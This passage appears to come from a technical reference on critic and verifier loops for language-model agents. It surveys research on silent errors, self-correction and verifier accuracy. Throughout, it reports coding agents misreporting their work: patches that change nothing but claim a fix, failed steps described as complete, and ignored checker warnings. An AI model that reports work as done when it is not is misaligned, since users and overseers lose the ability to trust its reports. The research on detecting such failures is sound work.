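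The largest gap was in FFmpeg, a program for processing audio and video. The researchers could run the tests on 56 of GPT-4o's 75 FFmpeg patches, and all 56 passed. The students judged only 10 of the 75 correct, so at least 46 of the passing patches were wrong. The same subtraction for each of the seven projects with tests shows that at least 69 of the 124 passing patches, or 56 percent, were wrong.

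Chong and colleagues explain that developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it. The existing tests then check only that a patch hasn't broken anything they cover, so even a patch that changes nothing will pass. GPT-4o returned 15 such patches. One left three functions unchanged but came with a statement that they had been fixed. Comparing the old and new files would catch these cases without a language model, but the larger group of patches that changed the code without fixing the bug would need a closer reading.

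GPT-4o was released in 2024, and the other two models were small enough to run on a laptop. The rate would presumably be lower for a current model, but an old test suite would be no better at detecting a remaining bug.

Security repairs can also fail silently. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) analyses 1,030 runs in which agents tried to repair vulnerable code, and confirms 170 cases where the tests passed but the vulnerability remained. It also concludes that tests and review by a language model were together not enough to detect such failures.

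### Counts from the second half of 2026

Newer models have replaced all four that Mehta tested, but later counts still include many silent errors. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) measures them most directly, because its experiment includes an execution loop. In September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer 30 questions from the data of Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, three times each. With a description of the dataset and a single attempt, 69 of the 90 programs ran and 46 gave exactly the right answer. With up to two repairs guided by error messages, all 90 ran and 69 were right. The other 21, nearly a quarter, were silent errors that the loop could not detect.

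Most of the 21 had the wrong form or unit. Four had wrong values, and two selected the wrong data. The error messages had no measurable benefit. The model also got 69 answers right when Necula resent the original request after a failed attempt without saying what had gone wrong.

Strict grading can create silent errors too. In an earlier version of the experiment, the instructions omitted two formatting rules that the grader enforced, and the score with the repair loop was 23.4 percentage points lower. Silent errors are also common elsewhere in data analysis. Yan and colleagues counted 405 silent errors among 580 runs that scored zero. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) covers 249 wrong submissions in finite element analysis, a method of engineering simulation.

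*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, on longer software projects. Each of the 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 large requests, and the agent must build on its own earlier code. The agents failed 65 percent of the steps. In a sample of their final reports, the agents described 52 percent of the failed steps as complete and mentioned no shortcoming. In another 26 percent, they named a failing check or missing feature but stopped anyway, usually with plenty of time left.

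The best models reported their failures more reliably. Of the steps that Opus 5.5 reported as complete with no shortcomings, 26 percent had failed, compared with 82 percent for Grok 4.7. Opus 5.5 also named a gap in 68 percent of its failed steps. Some of the failed steps reported as complete may be nearly right, because one failed check fails the whole step and mistakes carry over from earlier steps.

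In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in real use. They sampled 435 reports that coding agents had given to developers, and 37 percent contained a false or unsupported claim. In a separate collection of claims that agents had retracted after a user objected, 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved. For example, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the work to the wrong repository, which the tests did not check. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude 5 system cards, the safety reports published with its models, now include a score for "false completion claims".

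Zeng and colleagues also looked at why agents stopped too early. Many had checked their work only against the public tests or tests they had written themselves. One agent reversed two arguments in an email command because its own test used that order, although the official standard in its workspace specified the opposite. Successful runs of the same steps more often used an independent reference, such as the original application's behaviour or an official test suite. In other failures, the session already contained evidence of the error. One agent working on a Python migration ran a type checker that flagged 11 methods, and decided that this was acceptable. A critic with access to the session would have had that warning, although it might have dismissed it too.

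## When a critic loop helps and when it does harm: the arithmetic

Silent errors are common, so a critic has plenty to find. But a critic also reviews results that are already right, and a mistaken rejection can lead the generator to make a correct result wrong. Whether the score rises or falls depends on four rates and on how good the generator was to begin with.

### One round of review

Let p be the share of results that are correct before the review. The detection rate, s, is the share of wrong results that the critic rejects, and the repair rate, r, is the share of those that revision makes correct. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of correct results that the critic rejects, and the breakage rate, b, is the share of those that revision makes wrong. If the generator revises every rejected result once, the new share correct is

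p + (1 − p)·s·r − p·f·b

The middle term is the gain. A share 1 − p of the results is wrong, the critic rejects a fraction s of them, and revision fixes a fraction r of those rejected. Even a critic that finds every error produces no gain if the generator can't use its feedback to fix them. The last term is the loss, which comes from correct results that the critic rejects and revision then breaks. A false alarm adds only time and expense if the revised result is still correct.

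In a hypothetical run of 100 tasks, an agent gets 70 right, 5 programs crash, and 25 run but give wrong answers. An execution loop that repairs 80 percent of crashes fixes 4 of the 5, which brings the score to 74. It does not fix the 25 silent errors.

A critic with s = 0.5, r = 0.4, f = 0.1 and b = 0.3 now reviews the 99 finished results. On average, it rejects 12.5 of the 25 wrong ones, and revision fixes 5 of those. It also rejects 7.4 of the 74 correct ones, and revision breaks 2.2 of those. The score rises from 74 to about 76.8, a gain of fewer than 3 tasks from 99 reviews and about 20 revisions. More than a third of the rejections are mistaken.

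### Break-even

If the same critic reviews 100 results from a better generator, 95 right and 5 silently wrong, it recovers 1 and breaks 2.85, so the score falls from 95 to about 93.2. The critic is no worse than before, but there are now fewer wrong results for it to fix and more correct ones it can break.

The gain and the loss cancel when p = s·r / (s·r + f·b). With these rates, that is 0.2 / 0.23, or about 0.87. The critic helps a generator that is right less often than that and harms one that is right more often. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) expresses the same condition as a requirement that the share of wrong results fixed exceed p / (1 − p) times the share of correct results spoiled. This multiplier is 3 when p is 0.75 and 19 when p is 0.95. At 95 percent, a review that spoils more than one correct result in 19 lowers the score even if it fixes every error.

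Several researchers have measured these quantities for self-correction, in which a model reconsiders its own answer without any new information. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a Critique Score, the share of wrong answers that become right (s·r), and a Confidence Level, the share of right answers that stay right (1 − f·b). *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports equivalent recovery and harm rates for 29 openly available models. The table gives five of these results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The break-even column is calculated from the two rates beside it.

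| Model and benchmark | Source | Right before | Wrong made right | Right made wrong | Break-even | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | Yang and colleagues | 71.0% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 84% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | Yang and colleagues | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 88% | 92.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, GSM8K | Yang and colleagues | 95.7% | 7.5% | 0.1% | 99% | 95.9% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | Zhang | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | 87.6% |
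| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | Zhang | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | 88.2% |

By definition, scores rise below break-even and fall above it, but the break-even point varies. Llama 3.1 70B fixed a larger share of its errors than Olmo did, but its accuracy still fell because it spoiled correct answers nearly four times as often. Qwen2.5 72B fixed very few errors, but its accuracy rose slightly because it almost never changed a correct answer. Across Zhang's models, always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ and 10 of 28 on GSM8K.

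Asking for harsher criticism doesn't avoid this problem. Yang and colleagues prompted Llama 3 8B to look for errors in its answers. Averaged over three benchmarks, the model corrected 49 percent of its wrong answers, up from 29 percent, but it also made 32 percent of its right answers wrong, up from 9 percent. A prompt that encouraged confidence lowered both rates.

Before-and-after totals don't show how many answers a loop fixed and how many it broke, which someone trying to improve the loop would need to know. Reitich reanalyses an experiment in which GPT-4's score on 200 problems fell from 191 to 183 after self-correction. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so the model could have fixed between 0 and 9 answers and broken between 8 and 17.

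### Detection or repair

A low value of s·r could mean that the critic misses errors or that the generator can't fix them. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, measured detection and repair separately, using the formula above with errors in place of successes. Their checker was a program that compared models' claims about chemicals with databases. When it found a wrong claim, it gave the model the correct value and asked for a new answer. The repair rate was always between 0.80 and 0.97, but the detection rate ranged from 0.19 to 0.94. For molecular formulas, 22 percent of which were wrong at first, detection was 0.82 and repair 0.97. With those rates, the formula predicts a final error of 4.5 percent if the loop breaks no correct answers. The observed error was 4 percent.

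Repair was easy there because the checker supplied the answer. Polat and colleagues also tried a detector that flagged a value when repeated samples from the model disagreed. It raised the share of wrong formation energies (a measure of a compound's stability) that were caught from 19 percent to about 94 percent, but accuracy did not improve. The detector could not supply the correct value, and only 46 percent of the answers it sent back were correct after repair. It also flagged 94 percent of the correct answers from one model, Claude Sonnet 5.

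In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) told models which of their answers were wrong. This is equivalent to a critic with s = 1 and f = 0. Some models corrected more of their wrong answers than random reshuffling would have, and others corrected fewer. In the shop example from the start, "total by customer before averaging" gives the generator more information than "wrong" and less than "150", so one would expect a repair rate between those in the two studies.

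The repair rate may also fall as generators improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips made up 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22 percent of a stronger DeepSeek model's. Over three rounds of reflection, GPT-3.5 corrected 68 percent of its errors, while DeepSeek reached 20 percent in the first round and then stopped improving. If this pattern is general, the break-even point falls as p rises, but the comparison covers only three models.

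How often a revision breaks a correct program depends on what the generator receives with the rejection. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material written by another model, it broke 100. The breakage rate for mild, vague advice therefore may not predict the rate for detailed, mistaken advice.

### Stopping at the first approval

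The formula covers one review and one revision, but a critic loop usually reviews the revised result too and stops once the critic approves. The later reviews can catch results that a revision broke. If the hypothetical rates stayed the same in every round and there were no limit on rounds, the 74 correct results would become about 79 instead of 76.8, and break-even would rise from 0.87 to 0.92. But the critic approves half of the wrong results at the first review, and the loop doesn't review those again.

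Each round also gives a wrong result another chance of approval. If the generator never repairs the result and the critic's verdicts are independent, a critic with s = 0.5 approves it within three rounds with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. Even a critic with s = 0.9 approves it within three rounds 27 percent of the time, and within ten rounds 65 percent of the time. In a system with no limit on rounds, such as TopOptAgents, the critic would eventually approve the result unless its detection were perfect.

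Independence is a strong assumption, because a critic that reads the same result with the same prompt may well repeat its verdict. If it always did, the chance would stay at 0.5 however many rounds the loop ran. Real critics presumably fall between full independence and always repeating the same verdict.

An approval that follows a rejection is also weaker evidence of correctness than an immediate one. Under the hypothetical rates, 84 percent of results approved at the first review are correct, compared with 65 percent of those approved at the second. A system that reports only the final verdict does not show users this difference.

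Letting approved results leave the loop does have one advantage over having the model reconsider every answer in every round. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the second approach. If the rates are constant, accuracy converges to the break-even value wherever it starts. With the rates used here, a generator that began at 95 percent would drift down to 87 percent. The paper's predicted curves closely matched five rounds of actual self-correction.

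A loop can also have no effect because the critic approves every answer. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested Reflexion, in which a model judges its own answer and tries again only if it decides the answer is wrong. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, approved its own answer to every question on two benchmarks. Both s and f were zero, so the model never retried, and a log of its verdicts would have listed every answer as correct.

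### Spending the budget on fresh attempts

Reviews and revisions cost money that could pay for more attempts at the task. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of repairing programs with drawing the same number from scratch. When a program failed any of a full set of tests, the model explained the failure and rewrote the program. On a set of harder problems, GPT-4 did 1.05 times as well as fresh sampling when it wrote ten programs and repaired each failure once, but only 0.97 times as well when it wrote two programs and made ten repairs of each. The quality of the explanations limited the repairs. Replacing GPT-4's explanations with a human programmer's raised the share of successful repairs from 33 to 53 percent.

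Newer models do better at this. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) found that repair guided by error messages raised the scores of all seven models tested, and that more capable models did better with repair relative to fresh attempts. This study also used the benchmark's own tests to identify which programs needed repair, so there were practically no missed errors or false alarms. A critic without those tests would do worse. Even with the tests, the models repaired only about 45 percent of programs that ran but gave a wrong output, compared with about 77 percent of those that used an undefined name.

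Without tests to run, revision has mostly done worse than repeated sampling, which asks the same question several times and takes the most common answer. Mirzaei compared seven more elaborate methods with repeated sampling, using the same number of tokens for each. Across 36 comparisons, the more elaborate method was never reliably better, and it was reliably worse in ten. On competition mathematics, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 66.7 percent both on one attempt and after three rounds of self-criticism, but 73.0 percent when repeated sampling used the same number of tokens as the self-criticism. These were small models working on mathematics, where matching answers are easy to count.

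In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with more recent models and counted every call against the budget. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 of 60 mathematics problems with one attempt, 48 with a critique and revision, and 52 when it made three attempts and then chose among them. The last two methods had the same budget limit, but choosing among three attempts used nearly twice as much of it as revision did. In programming, revision reduced the same model's score from 99 to 98 out of 100. The one loss occurred because a critique was cut short and left an empty submission. The system could have avoided this by keeping the original program.

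The largest loss was in 160 tasks that involved operating apps, where having the model review its work every two steps cut its successes from 78 to 55. The model could not undo its actions in these tasks, and the reviews took place during the work, so this is weak evidence about a critic that checks only finished results.

At least one clear result goes in the other direction. *SimAuthor* (2026) compares 100 attempts by an iterative system for writing scientific simulators with about 380 independent attempts that used roughly the same number of tokens. The iterative system reached a higher best score on all six tasks, for example 0.738 against 0.530. The scores give partial credit, so improving a partly successful attempt may work better than starting over.

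Fresh attempts help only if they differ from each other. Suppose a generator is right 40 percent of the time. If each attempt at a task has an independent 40 percent chance of success, five attempts will include at least one right answer on 92 percent of tasks. But if the generator always solves the same 40 percent of tasks and always misreads the rest, five attempts will still solve only 40 percent. The coding agents that Mehta tested were much closer to the second case, because they tended to repeat the same misreading. A critic's instruction changes the generator's input, so it may break this pattern.

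Polat and colleagues found that choosing the best of eight samples beat correction on formation energies, with 21 percent wrong versus 24 percent, because the right value was often among the samples. Correction did better on the molecular formulas of rare compounds, many of which the models had never learned and sampling could not produce.

A person or a program must also choose among the attempts. Critics and selectors both rely on judging being easier than producing, which researchers call the generation–verification gap. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the gap as positive when a verifier picking from several candidates is right more often than a single attempt. *Mind the Gap* (2024) adds that no verifier, however good, can improve results if the generator always produces the same output.

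Mirzaei's mathematics results include both negative and positive gaps. A 3-billion-parameter model chose a correct answer from eight of its own 52.0 percent of the time, which was worse than its 55.7 percent with a single sample. The 7-billion-parameter model chose correctly 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 67.9 percent for a single sample. But a positive gap doesn't guarantee a good critic, because a selector can compare candidates with each other, while a critic normally has one result and must decide whether to reject it.

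### Errors that the generator and critic share

So far, s has been a single detection rate for all errors. In practice, a critic will find some kinds much more easily than others. Suppose the 25 silent errors in the hypothetical example consist of 15 slips, which the critic detects 80 percent of the time, and 10 misreadings of the request that it shares with the generator, which it detects only 5 percent of the time. The critic still rejects 12.5 of the 25, so the overall detection rate remains 0.5 and the result of one round is the same.

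The difference appears when a designer adds more reviews. Three independent reviews, any one of which can reject a result, would catch about 22 of the 25 errors if each review had a 50 percent chance of detecting each error. With the split above, they would catch about 16, including only 1.4 of the 10 misreadings. The extra reviews would also produce more false alarms.

This critic does worse with a better generator. If the next model makes none of the 15 slips, it gets 89 tasks right but still makes the 10 misreadings. The critic then recovers 0.2 of a task and breaks 2.7. The break-even accuracy for these errors is 0.40, far below the 0.87 implied by the average detection rate. A detection rate measured on an older model's mistakes can therefore be badly misleading for a newer model.

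*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) models a similar effect over many rounds of correction. Each round shrinks the errors the verifier can detect by a constant fraction. The errors it can't detect set a floor on the remaining error, unless the corrections happen to generalise to them. In the finite element study in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, the agent's tests contained the same error as its code in 28.5 percent of the 249 failed runs, which gives an idea of how often an agent checking its own work has such blind spots.

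Shared errors can also distort the measurement of s. If an experiment's grader has the same blind spot as the critic, it counts the errors that both miss as correct results, and the critic's detection rate looks higher than it is. Polat and colleagues recognised this risk in their study because their checker and grader used the same code to find claims in the text. To guard against it, they scored the models' original errors directly against the databases.

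## Laboratory tests: whether a critic finds errors the generator missed

A critic's detection rate is hard to measure in ordinary use because nobody knows how many errors the results contain. In a laboratory test, researchers plant errors in results, or collect results that people have already marked as right or wrong, and count how many errors the critic finds.

The early evidence on models that check their own work was discouraging. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) summarises two papers from 2024. Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could make their answers worse. Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the research on self-correction and found no successful case that relied on feedback from a prompted language model, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

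Those findings did not show why a model fails to correct an error. It may not know the right answer, or it may know the answer and never check its output. A critic could help in the second case without any new information, but in the first it would need something the generator lacked, such as a plot of the finished design or the contents of a database.

### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates the two causes by showing a model the same wrong answer in two places and changing nothing else. In one version, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. In the other, Tsui inserts the wrong answer into the model's own reply, as if the model had written it, and lets the model continue. In one example, the model corrected a user's message that gave 3 as the answer to 1 + 1, but stopped without correcting the 3 when it was in its own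 reply.

The test has three sets of questions. The first contains 286 trivial questions like this one. The second contains 1,313 school mathematics problems, each with an error that GPT-4.1 planted in the worked solution. The third contains 448 harder problems with errors that language models had actually made.

Tsui calls the gap between the two versions the "self-correction blind spot". It is the percentage by which a model's correction rate drops when the error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that corrected 80 percent of the user's errors but 28 percent of its own would have a blind spot of 65 percent. The average was 64.5 percent for 14 open models that answer without a long reasoning phase. It was 52.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, two of the few commercial models that let a researcher write the start of the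 reply.

Adding the word "Wait" after the wrong answer reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average, so the models had much of the knowledge they needed. Tsui attributes the problem to training data. In the usual collections of example conversations, the typical answer contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections generated by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the typical example contains 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other.

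Reasoning models have a small blind spot for their own errors, and sometimes a negative one, meaning that they correct their own errors slightly more often than the user's. Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without reasoning, recovered from 4.5 percent of the errors in its own reply with reasoning off and 89.4 percent with it on. There are exceptions, such as a small reasoning model based on Llama that still had a blind spot of 49 percent on the trivial questions. But the blind spot seems to occur mostly in non-reasoning models, which developers now use less for difficult work.

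The blind spot is also weaker evidence about critics than about generators, because Tsui's test measures whether a model corrects itself without being asked to check anything. A critic is told to look for faults and receives the result as input, which is the more favourable of Tsui's two conditions. Tsui similarly suggests that systems with several agents may partly avoid the blind spot because each agent receives the others' output as external input.

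Tsui also tested real mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected in mathematics and factual answers. When these were presented as the user's mistakes, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. This is a lower limit on how many of the errors the models had the knowledge to catch. It also combines detection and repair, because Tsui counted a correction only if the model reached the right final answer.

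### A review in a fresh session

Song tested the related idea that a model reviews its work better in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Each artifact then received five planted errors (150 in total): a wrong fact, an internal contradiction, a problem with the intended environment, a passage that readers could misunderstand, and an omission. For example, one planted error in a function that counts business days made Saturday a working day.

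The same model then reviewed every artifact under four conditions, with three runs of each. The table shows the averages. F1 combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that match a planted error.

| Review | What the reviewer received | Planted errors found | Findings that match a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The whole production session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
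| Second self-review | The same session and the first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| New session with the prompt | The original prompt and the artifact | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Fresh session | The artifact only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |

The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song later checked the records and withdrew part of that claim. In one run of the single self-review, 92 percent of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so Song could not confirm that they came from the model and excluded the run. Without it, the fresh session's lead over a single self-review is not statistically significant (p = 0.26). The fresh session led by 37.2 percent to 25.7 in the first run, but the self-review was ahead in the second.

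The fresh session's advantage over a second review in the same session was statistically significant (p = 0.004). The second self-review produced about as many findings as the first, but fewer of them matched a planted error. This comparison is also flawed because the reviews in the production session were in Korean and those in new sessions were in English. Song's result therefore supports the narrow recommendation that a system that reviews a result twice should do the second review in a new session.

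The low detection rate itself matters more for critic loops. In the fresh session, the reviewer missed nearly three-quarters of the planted errors, including 60 percent of those Song rated critical. It found 48 percent of the wrong facts but only 13 percent of the errors about the intended environment. It reported an average of 4.5 problems per artifact, of which 1.4 matched a planted error and 3.1 did not. A generator given this list would get about two unsupported instructions for every sound one.

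Some of those 3.1 findings may have been correct, because a model wrote the artifacts and they probably contained faults that nobody had planted. The script that matched findings to errors also relied partly on shared keywords, even though the findings were in English and the error descriptions were in Korean. Both problems make the reviewer look worse than it was, though Song did not measure by how much.

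The new session that received both the original prompt and the artifact is the condition closest to a critic as this reference uses the word. It did no better than the session that received only the artifact, and perhaps worse (p = 0.057). But a careful reader could find most of the planted errors without knowing the request, so the prompt could add little. The experiment does not test whether a critic notices when otherwise sound work answers the wrong question.

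### Wrong tool outputs that look right

Verification did much better in a study of tool-using agents. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) built 100 artificial tasks that require tools such as a document search, an order lookup and a calculator. They introduced visible faults, such as a timeout or a malformed response. In a separate experiment, they introduced silent errors, where the tool returned plausible output in the correct format but with the wrong content.

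For the visible faults, the system completed 99.3 percent of tasks both with and without the verifier, but it needed fewer calls without it. For the silent errors, the five versions without a verifier delivered a wrong result in 13.2 to 17.6 percent of cases. With the verifier, the system delivered no wrong results and every task succeeded.

The figure of zero depends heavily on the design of the test. The main experiment used no live language model, and its wrong outputs came from templates. The experiment shows what a system gains if its verifier recognises every fault, but it is weak evidence about how often a model would recognise one. Suresh Babu and Agrawal also warn against treating the result as a guarantee for open-ended use.

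In a small additional test, a live model chose the tools, supplied the inputs and wrote the answers in 30 runs with the verifier and 30 without. Detection rose from 20.0 percent without the verifier to 46.7 percent with it, but final success rose only from 96.7 to 100 percent, a difference of one run. The tasks were too easy for better detection to affect the outcome much.

### A bias towards approval

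One large experiment found that models wrongly approve far more often than they wrongly reject. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 500 questions about C programs. Each question asked whether a program had a certain property, such as always terminating or never writing outside its memory. The property held in half of the questions. The correct answers came from an annual competition for program-verification tools.

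In one run, the 14 models together missed 1,069 violations and made 148 false reports. Half the questions involved a violation and half a sound program, so the models missed about 31 percent of the violations and wrongly reported one in about 4 percent of the sound programs. In the formula for a critic loop, the detection rate is therefore about 0.69 and the false alarm rate about 0.04.

Results varied widely around the average. Claude Opus 4.7 found 92.0 percent of the violations and Qwen3-Coder-30B found 38.7 percent, though both correctly judged at least 97 percent of the sound programs. Testing these two critics only on sound programs would therefore not reveal the difference between them. The gap between models was wider on longer programs. On those of 101 to 400 lines, Opus 4.7 found 82.8 percent of the violations and Mistral Large 3 found only 12.5 percent, though Mistral still correctly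 judged 98.5 percent of the sound programs.

Bayer and colleagues used Opus 4.7 to sort the missed violations by cause. In 44 percent, the model under test had overlooked the input or path that triggers the fault. In another 27 percent, it had found the fault but explained it away. One model worked out that a command writes 41 bytes into a 40-byte structure, but called this acceptable because the extra byte would still fall within the stack, an area of memory that the program uses. This was still a violation, because the question was whether the program ever writes outside the structure. A critic that reasons like this detects the error but approves the result anyway, like the coding agent that dismissed the 11 methods its type checker had flagged.

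Most of these tests ran with the models' extended reasoning switched off, which may exaggerate the bias. When Bayer and colleagues switched it on for Qwen3-32B, overall accuracy rose from 76.2 to 86.5 percent. Accuracy on sound programs stayed at about 95 percent, so the gain came from finding more violations. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not improve with reasoning until the researchers also trained it on about 3,200 records of real bugs from an analysis tool. The models judged programs they had not written, so a preference for their own output cannot explain the bias.

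Some checkers wrongly reject more often than they wrongly approve. In *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote programs to judge other agents' attempts at a task, and these programs erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions. The test set may have contributed to this pattern, since some of the wrong attempts were as easy to reject as an empty patch. OpenAI found that benchmark tests also reject correct solutions. A model reading a finished result can more easily accept an unexpected form of the answer, but it can also accept a bad excuse.

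The wording of the critic's task probably also matters. Bayer and colleagues asked for a verdict and got too many approvals. Song asked for a list of problems, and most of the findings matched no known error, even though each artifact contained five. Neither study compared the two instructions on the same material, so this explanation is only a guess.

### Hiding part of the record

In the shop example at the beginning, the critic could not tell that the figure 75 was wrong until it also had the code or the table. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) tested this dependence directly. Seven models each judged about 2,200 recorded agent runs, or pairs of runs, from four benchmarks, first with the full record and then with part of it hidden.

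The researchers hid evidence in three ways that also occur in working systems. They combined several small operations into one step, showed only the result a sub-agent returned and not its work, or replaced the early part of a long history with a marker, as happens when a system compacts its record to save space. Of the verdicts that were correct with the full record, 31.0 percent became wrong or were no longer given in the first case, 30.9 percent in the second and 20.3 percent in the third.

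Sheshanarayana and Goli did not count wrong verdicts that became right, so these percentages don't measure the fall in overall accuracy. Many of the original verdicts were also unreliable. On one benchmark of safety judgements, most models had a balanced accuracy of only 55 to 62 percent with the full record, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

A follow-up with two models on two benchmarks measured how much of the loss came from the missing evidence. Asking again with the same incomplete record recovered 23 to 33 percent of the lost verdicts, so that part of the loss came from unstable verdicts, even though the models ran at the setting meant to minimise randomness. This suggests that a critic's repeated verdicts on the same result can vary but are not fully independent. Adding back the names and order of the hidden actions recovered 34 to 54 percent, and restoring the exact record recovered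 74 to 83 percent. Over the whole experiment, full restoration recovered 85.5 percent of the lost verdicts but spoiled 5.2 percent of those that had survived.

The instructions affected what the models did when evidence was missing. With operations hidden, models that judged directly got 15.8 percent of their previously correct verdicts wrong and gave no verdict for 0.7 percent. When they first had to list their evidence and decide whether it was sufficient, they got 10.6 percent wrong and gave no verdict for 24.0 percent. The second set of instructions would be a poor fit for a system that needs an answer every time. But a system like MAKA can hand a case to a person, so a missing verdict is much safer there than a wrong one.

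This matters especially for multi-agent systems, whose critics often receive only what other agents pass on. The Critic in TopOptAgents has unusually complete information. If it received only the Coder's summary of its own work, it would be in the same position as the models that were given a sub-agent's result but not its actions.

### Letting the critic look things up

A long run may contain far more text than a model can read carefully, so some critics query the record instead of receiving all of it. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier called Sauron that works this way. It can inspect the final state, such as saved files and account settings, and the trace, a log of what the agent did and what its tools returned.

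In their example, a user asks an assistant to track February's spending and update a report on savings for a house. The assistant replies that the report is updated, which is true. One success criterion is that the report's Amazon total should match the account data. Sauron reads the saved report, which gives $1,147, then searches the trace for the account lookup and finds that the tool had returned $1,832.48. The run had no error message, and neither the reply nor the report alone would have exposed the mistake.

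Sauron also checks its own evidence. One model call investigates and proposes a claim, citing an exact location in the record. A separate step retrieves the passage at that location and tests the claim against it. If the claim is a number, this step compares the two directly. Otherwise it uses a model call that sees only the claim and the cited passage. A verdict stands only if claims that passed this test support it.

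Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron with four other verifiers on 100 recorded episodes. People had marked 2,586 criteria as met or unmet, and about 30 percent were unmet. The unmet criteria were the agent's own failures rather than planted errors. All five verifiers used GPT-5.6 Sol. The F1 score measures how well each verifier identified the unmet criteria.

| Verifier | Can read the final state | Can read the trace | F1 | Cost for 100 episodes |
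|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Yes | Yes | 0.96 | $298 |
| Gandalf | Yes | No | 0.92 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Yes | No | 0.92 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | No | No | 0.65 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Yes | Yes | 0.52 | $235 |

Autorubric reads only the agent's response, and its low score fits the results on hidden evidence. But access alone doesn't guarantee a good verdict, since Agent-as-a-Judge could read as much as Sauron and still scored barely above the roughly 0.46 that a verifier would get by marking every criterion as unmet. The five systems differ in many ways besides access, so the table cannot show how much each source of evidence helps. The trace seems to help with questions about what the agent did along the way. Sauron scored 0.97 on those questions and 0.96 on questions about the outcome, while Gandalf scored 0.90 and 0.93.

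The researchers also planted faults in other episodes from the same collection and paired each faulty version with a clean one, making 637 pairs. Some faults imitated an agent that fabricates a claim or takes a shortcut to satisfy its grader. Sauron caught 97 percent of them and raised a false alarm on 2 percent of the clean versions. Gandalf and Autorubric did worse, even when the researchers gave them the full trace.

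Sauron found nearly all the errors, while Song's reviewer found about a quarter, partly because Sauron used a newer model and had more evidence. Its task was also very different, because it received an average of 26 specific criteria per episode, which included comparing the Amazon total with the account data. Song's reviewer had to work out for itself what might be wrong. A critic in a working system usually has only the user's request and must derive criteria from it before checking the result. Sanayei and colleagues showed that a model can check stated criteria very reliably, but they didn't test whether it would have come up with the right ones.

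Zhang and colleagues tried to improve that earlier step. Their system tells the agent that writes a checking program exactly what the program can read, such as the messages and the database before and after the run. If none of this evidence can settle a requirement, the agent must mark it as unchecked and may not invent a substitute test. Where the database conflicts with the messages of the agent being checked, the database takes precedence, because an agent can write that it cancelled a booking without doing so.

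On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, this system scored 0.79 for agreement with the official verdicts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same coding agent without the additions scored 0.56. The improvement was smaller on software repairs, from 0.68 to 0.72. The additions also included a library of rules for particular fields and some general advice on writing checks, so the description of the evidence can explain only part of the improvement.

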